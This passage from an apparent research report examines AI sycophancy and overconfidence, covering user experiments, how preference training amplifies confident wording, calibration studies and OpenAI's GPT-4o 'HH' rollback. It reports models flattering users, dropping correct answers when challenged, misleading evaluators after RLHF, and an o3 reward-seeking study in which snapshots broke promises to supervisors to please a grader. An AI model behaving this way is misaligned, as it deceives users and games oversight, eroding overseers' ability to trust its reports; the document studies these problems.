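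The two sides moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The model's replies still included facts and objections that people hadn't considered, and choices converged more when the replies included more of them. People can converge on a bad decision, but in the tasks with a right answer, the chats also raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain that would move an average participant from the 50th to roughly the 55th percentile.

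The more sycophantic model was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument than an opposing one. It brought people's choices together less than the ordinary model did, but it didn't drive them apart compared with no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect an assistant to flatter them and discount its support accordingly. On this account, sycophancy does harm when people don't expect it or when it exceeds what they are used to. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, as the theory predicts, although frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

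They also looked for signs that the market would make matters worse:

- On the demand side, people found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that was weak.
- On the supply side, the researchers sent opening messages from the experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.
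- People showed no tendency to ask for AI advice on the decisions where it did the least to bring choices together.

This is good evidence that users don't always want more sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the market is harmless, because users may already be getting about as much as they like. Naveed and Fain's ratings suggest that a company might still lose customers if it offered a much less sycophantic model.

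### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model both with no advice and with a more sycophantic model. Advice from a model can be better than none and still worse than honest advice. Users can likewise prefer an agreeable assistant to a disapproving one without wanting it to flatter them more.

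Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between tasks that had a right answer and tasks that didn't. A right answer also doesn't guarantee that AI will help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a study in which 557 people had to discover a hidden rule. In the classic version of this task, a person who suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" may keep testing sequences that fit, and never find out that any rising sequence would do. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the study shows that using AI may strengthen this habit of looking only for confirmation.

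The user's stake in the answer may matter more. Someone investing an experimenter's money has no reputation to protect, while someone describing a fight with a friend has already acted and would like to have been right. The assistant can also read the whole investment problem but gets only one side of the fight, so even an assistant meant to be useful has fewer outside facts with which to correct the user.

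The quality of the advice also differs. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the assistant's advice was meant to help, and following it made people more accurate. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the assistant was sometimes instructed to argue for falsehoods, and people without feedback followed it almost as readily. Both results would occur if people tend to take an assistant's advice whatever its quality. Their accuracy would then depend on how good the model was, and a developer could learn little about that from their willingness to follow its advice.

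Finally, most of these experiments were short. Cheng and colleagues measured reactions after a single reply or conversation, and asked participants whether they would return without giving them the chance to. Jones and colleagues' participants had five conversations, and Conlon and Schwardmann's made ten decisions. People who consult the same assistant for a year have more time to see what happens after they follow its advice, such as a friend no longer calling or an investment failing.

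### Whether people notice

Long experience should help users only if they recognise what the assistant is doing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Many of these users had noticed the sycophancy. They complained that the model opened with gushing praise for ordinary questions and never pushed back.

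Some users ran their own tests. One who relied on ChatGPT for a new business fed it deliberately weak ideas and found that it supported them all. Others pretended to be a different person, put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they rephrased the question. But people who were isolated or coping with trauma often wanted an affirming reply and valued it.

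The study can't show how common such awareness is. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, so most of the posts came from people who had already noticed it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, by contrast, most participants failed to tell a more sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one. Several of the methods that worked for the Reddit users required knowledge that an ordinary user lacks. The business owner's test, for example, depended on knowing beforehand that the ideas were bad, so someone who has no opinion of her own can't use it.

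People may also notice flattery more easily than plain agreement. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either adapted its opinion to the user's or kept its own, and either paid compliments or stayed neutral. People could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please, but Conlon and Schwardmann report in their account of the same study that agreement without flattery increased trust. If this holds more widely, a developer could respond to complaints about flattery by removing the praise but leaving the unearned agreement, and users would then trust the chatbot more.

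Confident errors are even harder to notice than praise, because praise is visible in the answer itself, while an unjustified "certainly" looks the same as a justified one until the user learns the truth.

### A trial that would answer the question

A developer could test whether users prefer confident wrong answers by running a longer version of the tests it already uses. For three months, two groups of users would get the same answers in different wording. One group's assistant would sound moderately more confident than its accuracy justified, while the other's confidence would match its accuracy. The trial would include only low-risk questions whose answers become clear later, such as sports results, delivery times or whether a repair will work. In each group, half the users would receive a message whenever an earlier answer turned out to be wrong, and the other half would learn of errors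 only through their own experience.

The trial would have to record each reaction separately. Thumbs-up clicks would show which answers people liked. To measure belief, the trial would occasionally ask users how likely they thought an answer was to be right. Users could also report whether they had acted on the advice. At the end, everyone would try both assistants and choose one to keep.

The users who got no messages matter most, because nearly everyone who uses a chatbot today is in their position. If they kept the more confident assistant while those who got messages dropped it, the assistant would be keeping users because they don't see its mistakes. If both groups dropped it, ordinary experience would be enough to correct the feedback loop, as defenders of users' choices expect. If both kept it, people might simply like a confident manner and tolerate occasional errors.

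University researchers would struggle to recruit enough people for such a trial. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d between two return rates near p takes about 16p(1 − p)/d² people in each group. If about 60% of users return and the wording changes that by one percentage point, each group needs about 38,000 people. Detecting a one-point change in that effect due to the messages takes twice as many people in each of the four groups, or about 307,000 in total. That is 200 times the number in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but about 0.03% of the billion people who they say use ChatGPT every week.

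## Whether training on preferences makes models sound surer

Training can turn a mild preference for confident answers into a strong habit, as in the houseplant example. This follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which combines reward models with reinforcement learning. It is harder to establish whether this effect explains the overconfidence of real models, because other stages of training also make them overconfident.

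### How a slight taste becomes a strong habit

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to make the following loss, averaged over all the pairs of answers that people have compared, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is an answer's score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability, 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Since people disagree, no set of scores fits every choice, and the best scores are those that match how often each answer wins. If users pick the confident wording 55% of the time, the confident wording should score log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, more than the hedged one.

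Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus β times a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem, in which each answer's

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(reward/β).

(They write β for the inverse of the penalty used here.) With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the confident wording by e², or about 7.4. A model that sounded confident half the time before training will do so about 88% of the time afterwards. The multiplier is roughly the voters' odds of preferring the confident wording, 55 to 45, raised to the tenth power.

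The effect also depends on how often the model used the confident wording before training. If it had done so only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues show that training on preferences changes little when the starting model nearly always answers the same way.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the system, by having it write several answers and showing only the one with the highest score. If the answers differ only in tone, each is equally likely to be confident or hedged, and the reward model scores confident answers higher, then the best of three will be confident unless all three are hedged. Users would therefore see a confident answer 87.5% of the time. The result would be the same if users had picked the confident wording only 51% of the time, because the highest-scoring answer is shown however small its lead.

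### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the reward model matches users' preferences exactly and that training reaches the best possible solution. Real training only approximates both. The value of β also means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

A bigger simplification is to assume that the two answers differ only in tone. If users also pick a right answer over a wrong one 75% of the time, being right adds about 1.1 points of reward, and a hedged right answer easily beats a confident wrong one. Training magnifies this preference too, multiplying the odds of the right answer by about 59,000 when β = 0.1. A model that can produce the right answer will therefore almost always do so, but one that can only guess can still get more reward by sounding sure. Preference training could thus make a model more accurate overall while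 making its guesses sound as certain as the answers it can reliably get right.

Users can't stop training from making a model sound surer just by rejecting obvious bluffs. Suppose one in ten of a model's confident answers to a question is so absurd that 99% of users prefer the hedged answer, while 55% prefer each of the other nine. Confident answers then score lower on average than hedged ones. But after training with β = 0.1, about 87% of the model's answers will be confident, because training removes the absurd ones and makes the other confident ones more common.

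### Agreement in preference data

Real preference data contain tastes of about this size. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential features, though truthfulness helped an answer too. Under the assumptions above, a six-point advantage would raise the frequency of a habit from 50% to 92%.

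The evidence from training Anthropic's Claude 2 is mixed. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to whether users liked a piece of writing, and it repeated their mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, that model repeated users' mistakes less often. They suggest the results were mixed because agreement is only one of many things the reward model scores. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so that stage can't have been the only cause.

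Shapira and colleagues have since measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer, and generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

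Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief may take a correction for an error. If they are right, users' ratings of answers to their own questions, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up, will reward agreement more than an independent rater's judgement would.

### Dislike of doubt

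The evidence on confidence is less direct. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models 284 multiple-choice questions, using dozens of prompts that requested reasoning, an indication of certainty, or both. On average, 20% of the answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Of the certain answers, 47% were wrong. The researchers also examined reward models, preference data, and models before and after post-training (the training that follows pre-training). They concluded that training on human feedback was a key cause of the overconfidence and that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

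Disliking doubt differs slightly from liking certainty, but the difference may not matter much to a reader. Zhou and colleagues also asked 25 people whether they would rely on an answer after seeing only its opening words. The participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A model can therefore gain most of the trust that certainty brings by leaving out words like "probably". *Wrong with Confidence* shows that recent models often do leave them out.

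Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models by adding a random confidence score to each of two copies of the same answer, between 7 and 10 out of 10 for one copy and between 0 and 3 for the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. The researchers also found that chat models' stated confidence varied a good deal between questions before preference training but was nearly always high afterwards.

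These experiments provide the clearest link between reward models and stated confidence, but they don't show that raters preferred confident answers. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely include confidence scores. A reward model may have scored answers marked "Confidence: 2" lower because people who write such things are often wrong. If so, the bias comes from how the reward model generalises, and it could persist even if raters had no preference for confident answers.

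### Approval without correctness

Confident wording is more than a minor problem because people sometimes approve of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong.

The researchers also trained models that were rewarded only for correctness, which meant giving the right answer to a question or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. The reward did not improve the explanations, so evaluators on the question-answering task were often unconvinced and said they were unsure. A developer who compared models by approval would have seen little reason to choose the more accurate one.

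More recent work suggests that a model can also learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

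| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two versions grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the model had become far more sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences.

The experiment used an automated grader of tasks, so it doesn't show that chat models learn to please users in the same way. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. But if chat models did learn this, they would have no fixed preference for confident wording. They might sound sure to raters who like certainty and cautious in a test that penalises bluffing. They would then look better calibrated in the test than they are in ordinary use. The result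 also shows that we shouldn't assume automated grading will solve the problem, because the researchers found it under automated grading.

### Overconfidence that nobody voted for

Training can make a model overconfident even if raters don't prefer confident answers. In the houseplant example, the model might start by naming overwatering 70% of the time and a lack of nitrogen 30% of the time, which is how often each is the cause. If raters always learn the cause and vote for the right diagnosis, overwatering wins 70% of the votes. With a fairly strong penalty, β = 1, training multiplies the model's original odds of 7 to 3 by another 7 to 3, and the probability it gives to overwatering rises to about 84%. With β = 0.1, it is close to 100%. Overwatering is still the most likely diagnosis, but the model now names it more often than it is the cause.

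Most studies of calibration measure these probabilities, which users don't see. A model with distorted probabilities could still hedge in words, so the studies don't directly measure how sure a model sounds. The usual statistic is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

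*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with their pre-trained versions on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points to the error. The increase from post-training ranged from about 2 points for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma model, so a large increase isn't an unavoidable result of turning a model into an assistant.

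Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer came from the user. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that, on a harder test, calibration error in seven models rose from 2–7 points after pre-training to 33–66 points after post-training. Accuracy rose in some models and fell in others.

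Neither comparison can show how much of the damage comes from preferences, because post-training also includes fine-tuning on example answers. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning alone can harm calibration. In that study, label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over words other than the one in the example, lowered calibration error for every model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that part of the overconfidence comes from treating each example as the only acceptable answer.

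Fine-tuning on examples can also improve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small model on the same data in several ways. Its calibration error was 3.4 points after fine-tuning on examples and 13.5 after reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, had a similar effect to reinforcement learning. But the data covered the test tasks and gave the model practice in judging its own answers. General-purpose examples offer neither advantage, which may be why they worsen calibration.

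### Surer, but easier to sway

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed stage-by-stage evidence. The researchers tested 13 snapshots from five model families, and measured how firmly each model held an answer by how far its first choice led its second. Post-training multiplied this lead by between 2 and 20. The lead grew at every stage in the OLMo 2 family, and during both fine-tuning and preference training in the Tülu 3 family. The finished models typically gave their first choice a probability of 89% or more, well above their accuracy. These models were fairly small, but larger ones, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed a similar increase.

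The same training made models more likely to abandon their answers. The researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and suggests no alternative. Pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model abandoned its answers more often than its pre-trained version did. Even among the fifth of answers they held most firmly, post-trained models abandoned between 6% and 52%. When the user named a wrong alternative, they adopted it 61% to 100% of the time.

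This habit was already present after fine-tuning on examples. Preference training then weakened it in Tülu 3 and strengthened it in OLMo 2, so the effect depends on how the developer does the preference training.

Pre-trained models showed a different kind of sycophancy before any post-training. If a question came with a remark such as "I think the answer is B", they shifted towards B, and they gave a professor's opinion more weight than that of a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy partly because some measured this deference and others measured whether models gave in during a conversation.

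An assistant may therefore state a wrong answer very confidently, yet give up a right one as soon as the user objects. Users naturally check an answer by asking "Are you sure?", but they would learn little from such an assistant's reply.

### Training for warmth

A developer can make a model more sycophantic without rewarding agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made the assistant's replies in real conversations warmer while trying to keep their content the same. They then fine-tuned five finished chat models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

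The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about general facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points above that of the original models on plain questions, 11 points above when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points above when the user expressed sadness. When three of the models were instead fine-tuned on cold, concise replies, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower, so the extra mistakes probably came from warmth rather than from fine-tuning in general. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

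The experiment used no preference data and didn't measure how confident the models sounded. But users do ask for warmth, as OpenAI learned when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o. If a developer responds by training the next model to be warmer, users who wanted only a friendlier tone may also get more wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects when they instructed a model to be warm instead of training it to be, which is one reason to offer personality settings rather than retrain the default model.

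### What the remedies achieve

Developers can change the reward so that it favours confidence only when an answer is good. Leng and colleagues further trained a reward model to give higher scores to high confidence in answers people had chosen and to low confidence in answers they had rejected. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with the corrected rewards had a calibration error 6.4 points lower than one trained in the ordinary way, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. The two models did about equally well in tests of general conversation.

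Their method is cheap because it needs no answer key, but it assumes that the answer raters choose is the better one. If raters choose a confident mistake because they believe it, the corrected reward will train the model to be confident about that mistake.

When questions have known answers, a developer can use the Brier score, which penalises a model by the square of the difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.30 if it claims certainty and 0.21 if it states 70%, and any other stated confidence gives a higher average penalty than 0.21. The score therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it does not directly help with responses that nobody can mark as right or wrong, such as advice about a quarrel.

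To stop training from making a model more sycophantic, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's mistake. They calculate the smallest deduction that would work. In the simplest case, with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, this smallest deduction equals the gap between their rewards. However, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and training may exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues haven't measured how much the correction would reduce the model's other abilities.

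Better-informed raters might help too. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers a correction of a common misconception and a persuasive defence of it, without letting them look anything up. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers then had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic replies to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model rated a reply that endorsed the mistake best about 75% of the time. A hypothetical judge who always preferred the truth would have chosen such a reply about 25% of the time, when the model had produced nothing better. Better judgement could therefore help considerably, but the researchers didn't test how much of this improvement real experts would achieve, or what it would cost.

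### How much comes from preferences

No study has measured how much of a model's overconfidence comes from raters' tastes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes much of the problem to neglect, arguing that calibration deteriorates because developers train for what they measure and seldom measure calibration. On this account, preference data are one of several causes, along with the chat format and benchmarks that reward guessing.

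Leng and colleagues' comparisons are good evidence that preference training adds to stated overconfidence, since the models they tested had already been fine-tuned. But fine-tuning can also do damage, and the houseplant calculation shows that reinforcement learning can distort a model's probabilities even with perfect raters. Preference training is less clearly to blame for sycophancy than its reputation suggests. Some deference comes from pre-training, the tendency to back down when challenged appears during fine-tuning, and preference training sometimes reduces sycophancy.

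A developer could measure how much raters' tastes contribute to a model's confidence by training two copies of the same fine-tuned model. The first would learn from ordinary preference data. The second would learn from the same pairs of answers, but an editor would first rewrite both answers in each pair to sound equally sure, and new raters would choose between them. Any extra confidence in the first copy would come from differences in how sure the original answers sounded, and any overconfidence in the second would have other causes.

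As users become more trusting, the trust loop can increase only the part of a model's confident tone that comes from people's preferences. If that part is small, more trust will do little to make the next model sound surer. But users who learned to distrust confident answers would also do little to make it more careful, so the developer would have to correct the rest of the training.

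## Whether usage figures decide which model is released

A developer that finds that a finished model behaves badly can decline to release it. Its decision depends partly on how much weight it gives to usage figures, and outsiders rarely learn how much that is. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case, because the company explained one bad release in detail and reporters later interviewed its staff.

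### How OpenAI came to watch usage

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to start tracking use of its products by the hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial because until then a research demonstration had succeeded if it impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

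Small differences in return rates compound. If 90% of users stay from one month to the next, about 28% remain after a year, compared with about 32% if 91% stay. An update that raised the monthly rate from 90% to 91% would therefore leave the company with about 14% more of its original users after a year.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI also came to rely more on users' one-click feedback in training. This helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it also significantly raised engagement, which the company tracked on internal dashboards of daily active users.

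That rise could mean people were rewarding the model's manner rather than its ability. It could also mean that the new versions explained things more clearly or handled everyday requests better.

### The release of HH

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For the April 2025 update, engineers built many candidates with slightly different training recipes. The company kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried them on some of its users. The winner was a version that staff called HH.

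Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, on 24 and 25 April, and users began complaining at once. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

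HH combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, a flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. With the training formula from the previous section and β = 0.1, a model that flattered half the time before training would flatter about 20% of the time afterwards. Moving ten percentage points of weight to the thumbs signal raises that to 35%, and moving another ten raises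 it to 55%. Someone who tested either change alone would see a model that still flattered less than half the time.

### What OpenAI and its staff say about the decision

OpenAI and the New York Times agree on why the company released HH. OpenAI wrote that it did so because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Their accounts differ on other points, and much of the Times's version comes from unnamed employees.

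| Point | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Basis for the Times's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily | Four unnamed employees |
| Testers' doubts | Some felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | Staff opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
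| Cause | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked | No source given |
| Version restored | "More balanced" than HH | GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic | A public post by Sam Altman |

The disagreement over testers' doubts matters most because, if the three employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before the release, not just sensed that something was wrong. Both versions could be literally true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but testers did not record it in their results. Either way, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Those who doubted HH therefore had no figure for sycophancy to set against its return rate.

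Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the episode to errors in training and measurement rather than an attempt to hook users. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of which looked good, and notes that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. People who train models' behaviour at several labs told Lambert that they were not thinking about user retention at all.

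Usage can decide which model is released even if the people who train the candidates ignore return rates, because their colleagues may use those rates to choose between them. Suppose usefulness and flattery vary independently across five candidates and affect return rates equally. The candidate with the highest return rate will, on average, be 0.82 standard deviations more useful and 0.82 more flattering than a typical candidate. A candidate chosen for usefulness alone would, on average, be 1.16 standard deviations more useful and no more flattering.

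Screening candidates for intelligence first, as OpenAI did, could make this worse. The remaining candidates would be more alike in usefulness, so flattery would account for more of the difference in their return rates. If usefulness affected those rates only half as much as flattery did, the chosen model would gain 0.52 standard deviations of usefulness and 1.04 of flattery.

### Growth targets after the withdrawal

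OpenAI went back to GG, which had the same problem. After HH, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. Both capability and usage therefore influenced this decision.

In its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if flattery pleases people at first and annoys them later. But HH had also done well on whether users came back daily, which takes longer to measure than clicks. A test would have to run long enough for people to tire of the flattery, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long that is.

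The pressure to grow increased that autumn, after some users had protested that GPT-5 was cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That was a modest target for ChatGPT, whose weekly users had roughly tripled in the year to November, growing by nearly 10% a month, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). Daily and weekly figures can diverge, but the target suggests that growth had slowed.

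In his "code red" memo of December, Altman told staff to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues take this to mean more training on one-click feedback from users, rather than on professionals' judgements of the answers. They report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from the engagement it brought.

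Whether this could produce another HH depends on how much weight OpenAI gives these signals, and the example above shows that modest changes in weight can have large effects. "User signals" could also include complaints, so the memo alone does not show that OpenAI went back to rewarding flattery. GPT-5.2, which followed within weeks, does not show this either. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the model had been in development for months and that the code red had not set its release date.

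OpenAI's leaders seem to believe that warmer models help ChatGPT grow. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in early 2026 that growth had slowed after GPT-5, which some users found colder and less of an advance than they had expected. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, short of the billion that OpenAI had hoped for by the end of 2025. The leaders told investors that growth had recovered thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer. They had an interest in telling investors that they had fixed the problem, and other improvements may have helped. But if they believe that warmth brings growth, they have a reason to release warmer models even if they are wrong.

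### Speed against careful reasoning

Usage figures can also favour quick answers over careful ones. GPT-5 came with a router that sent harder questions to slower models, which reason before answering. WIRED's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's model router system for most users* (2025) reports that the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI later stopped routing free users' questions this way. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced daily active users.

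The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports the source's explanation that reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and adds that they cost OpenAI more to run. OpenAI cited feedback from users. With three plausible motives and one anonymous source, it is hard to say how much the usage figures mattered.

A later, better-documented change came in January 2026, when OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2's reasoning version because, according to its *Model Release Notes*, "users prefer faster responses". Paying customers could still select a longer setting. Tests of user preference will tend to undervalue longer thinking, because users notice the wait but may never notice a mistake that more thinking would have prevented. Still, many questions need little thought, so users may be right to want a quick reply.

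### Whether behaviour now blocks a launch

OpenAI has promised to block launches over bad behaviour even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence against a model is a tester's judgement. After withdrawing HH, the company also promised to publish known limitations with each update and to consider adding a testing phase with volunteers.

OpenAI's release notes show it correcting models' behaviour after launch. They list only what it released, so they can't show whether it has blocked a launch. In June 2025 the company withdrew a new version of o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring had flagged more content as a problem. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then its model for everyday chats, to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI deserves some credit for this, since teasers probably keep people talking. But users had already seen them, so OpenAI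 had either missed them in its checks before release or let them through.

In another update that month, OpenAI said it had reduced GPT-5.3 Instant's "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" and that the changes directly reflected users' feedback. Fewer caveats would make the model sound more certain, but less declarative phrasing would have the opposite effect. OpenAI gave no measurements, so the overall effect is unknown. The update is still rare evidence that users' reactions affect how certain ChatGPT sounds, and that some users object to too much certainty as well as too much hedging.

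Accuracy has improved in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine and law. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that errors fell again in August. On financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer answers with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, gave 62% fewer. OpenAI also says it tuned Sol to offer a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful".

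These figures are evidence against the idea that a developer who tracks usage will neglect accuracy. OpenAI has also promoted the same models as more pleasant to use, and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes everyday conversations as both more useful and "more enjoyable". Axios suggests that the changes could make people rely on ChatGPT more. If the model makes fewer mistakes, some of that extra reliance is justified, but the fall in errors doesn't show whether the model sounds appropriately unsure when it is still wrong.

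By September 2026 OpenAI had alignment tests that could block a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says Astra had to pass them before staff could widely use it as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these tests mainly because Astra was so good at hacking, not to check whether a chat model flatters people. The card also reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of whether a model encourages emotional reliance in users under 18.

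OpenAI therefore appears to take behaviour more seriously than it did in April 2025. The strongest evidence that it had kept its promise would be a decision to hold back a model because testers disliked its manner, even though users preferred it and returned to it. Outsiders would learn of such a decision only if OpenAI or its staff disclosed it.

### Grok 4.1 and other companies

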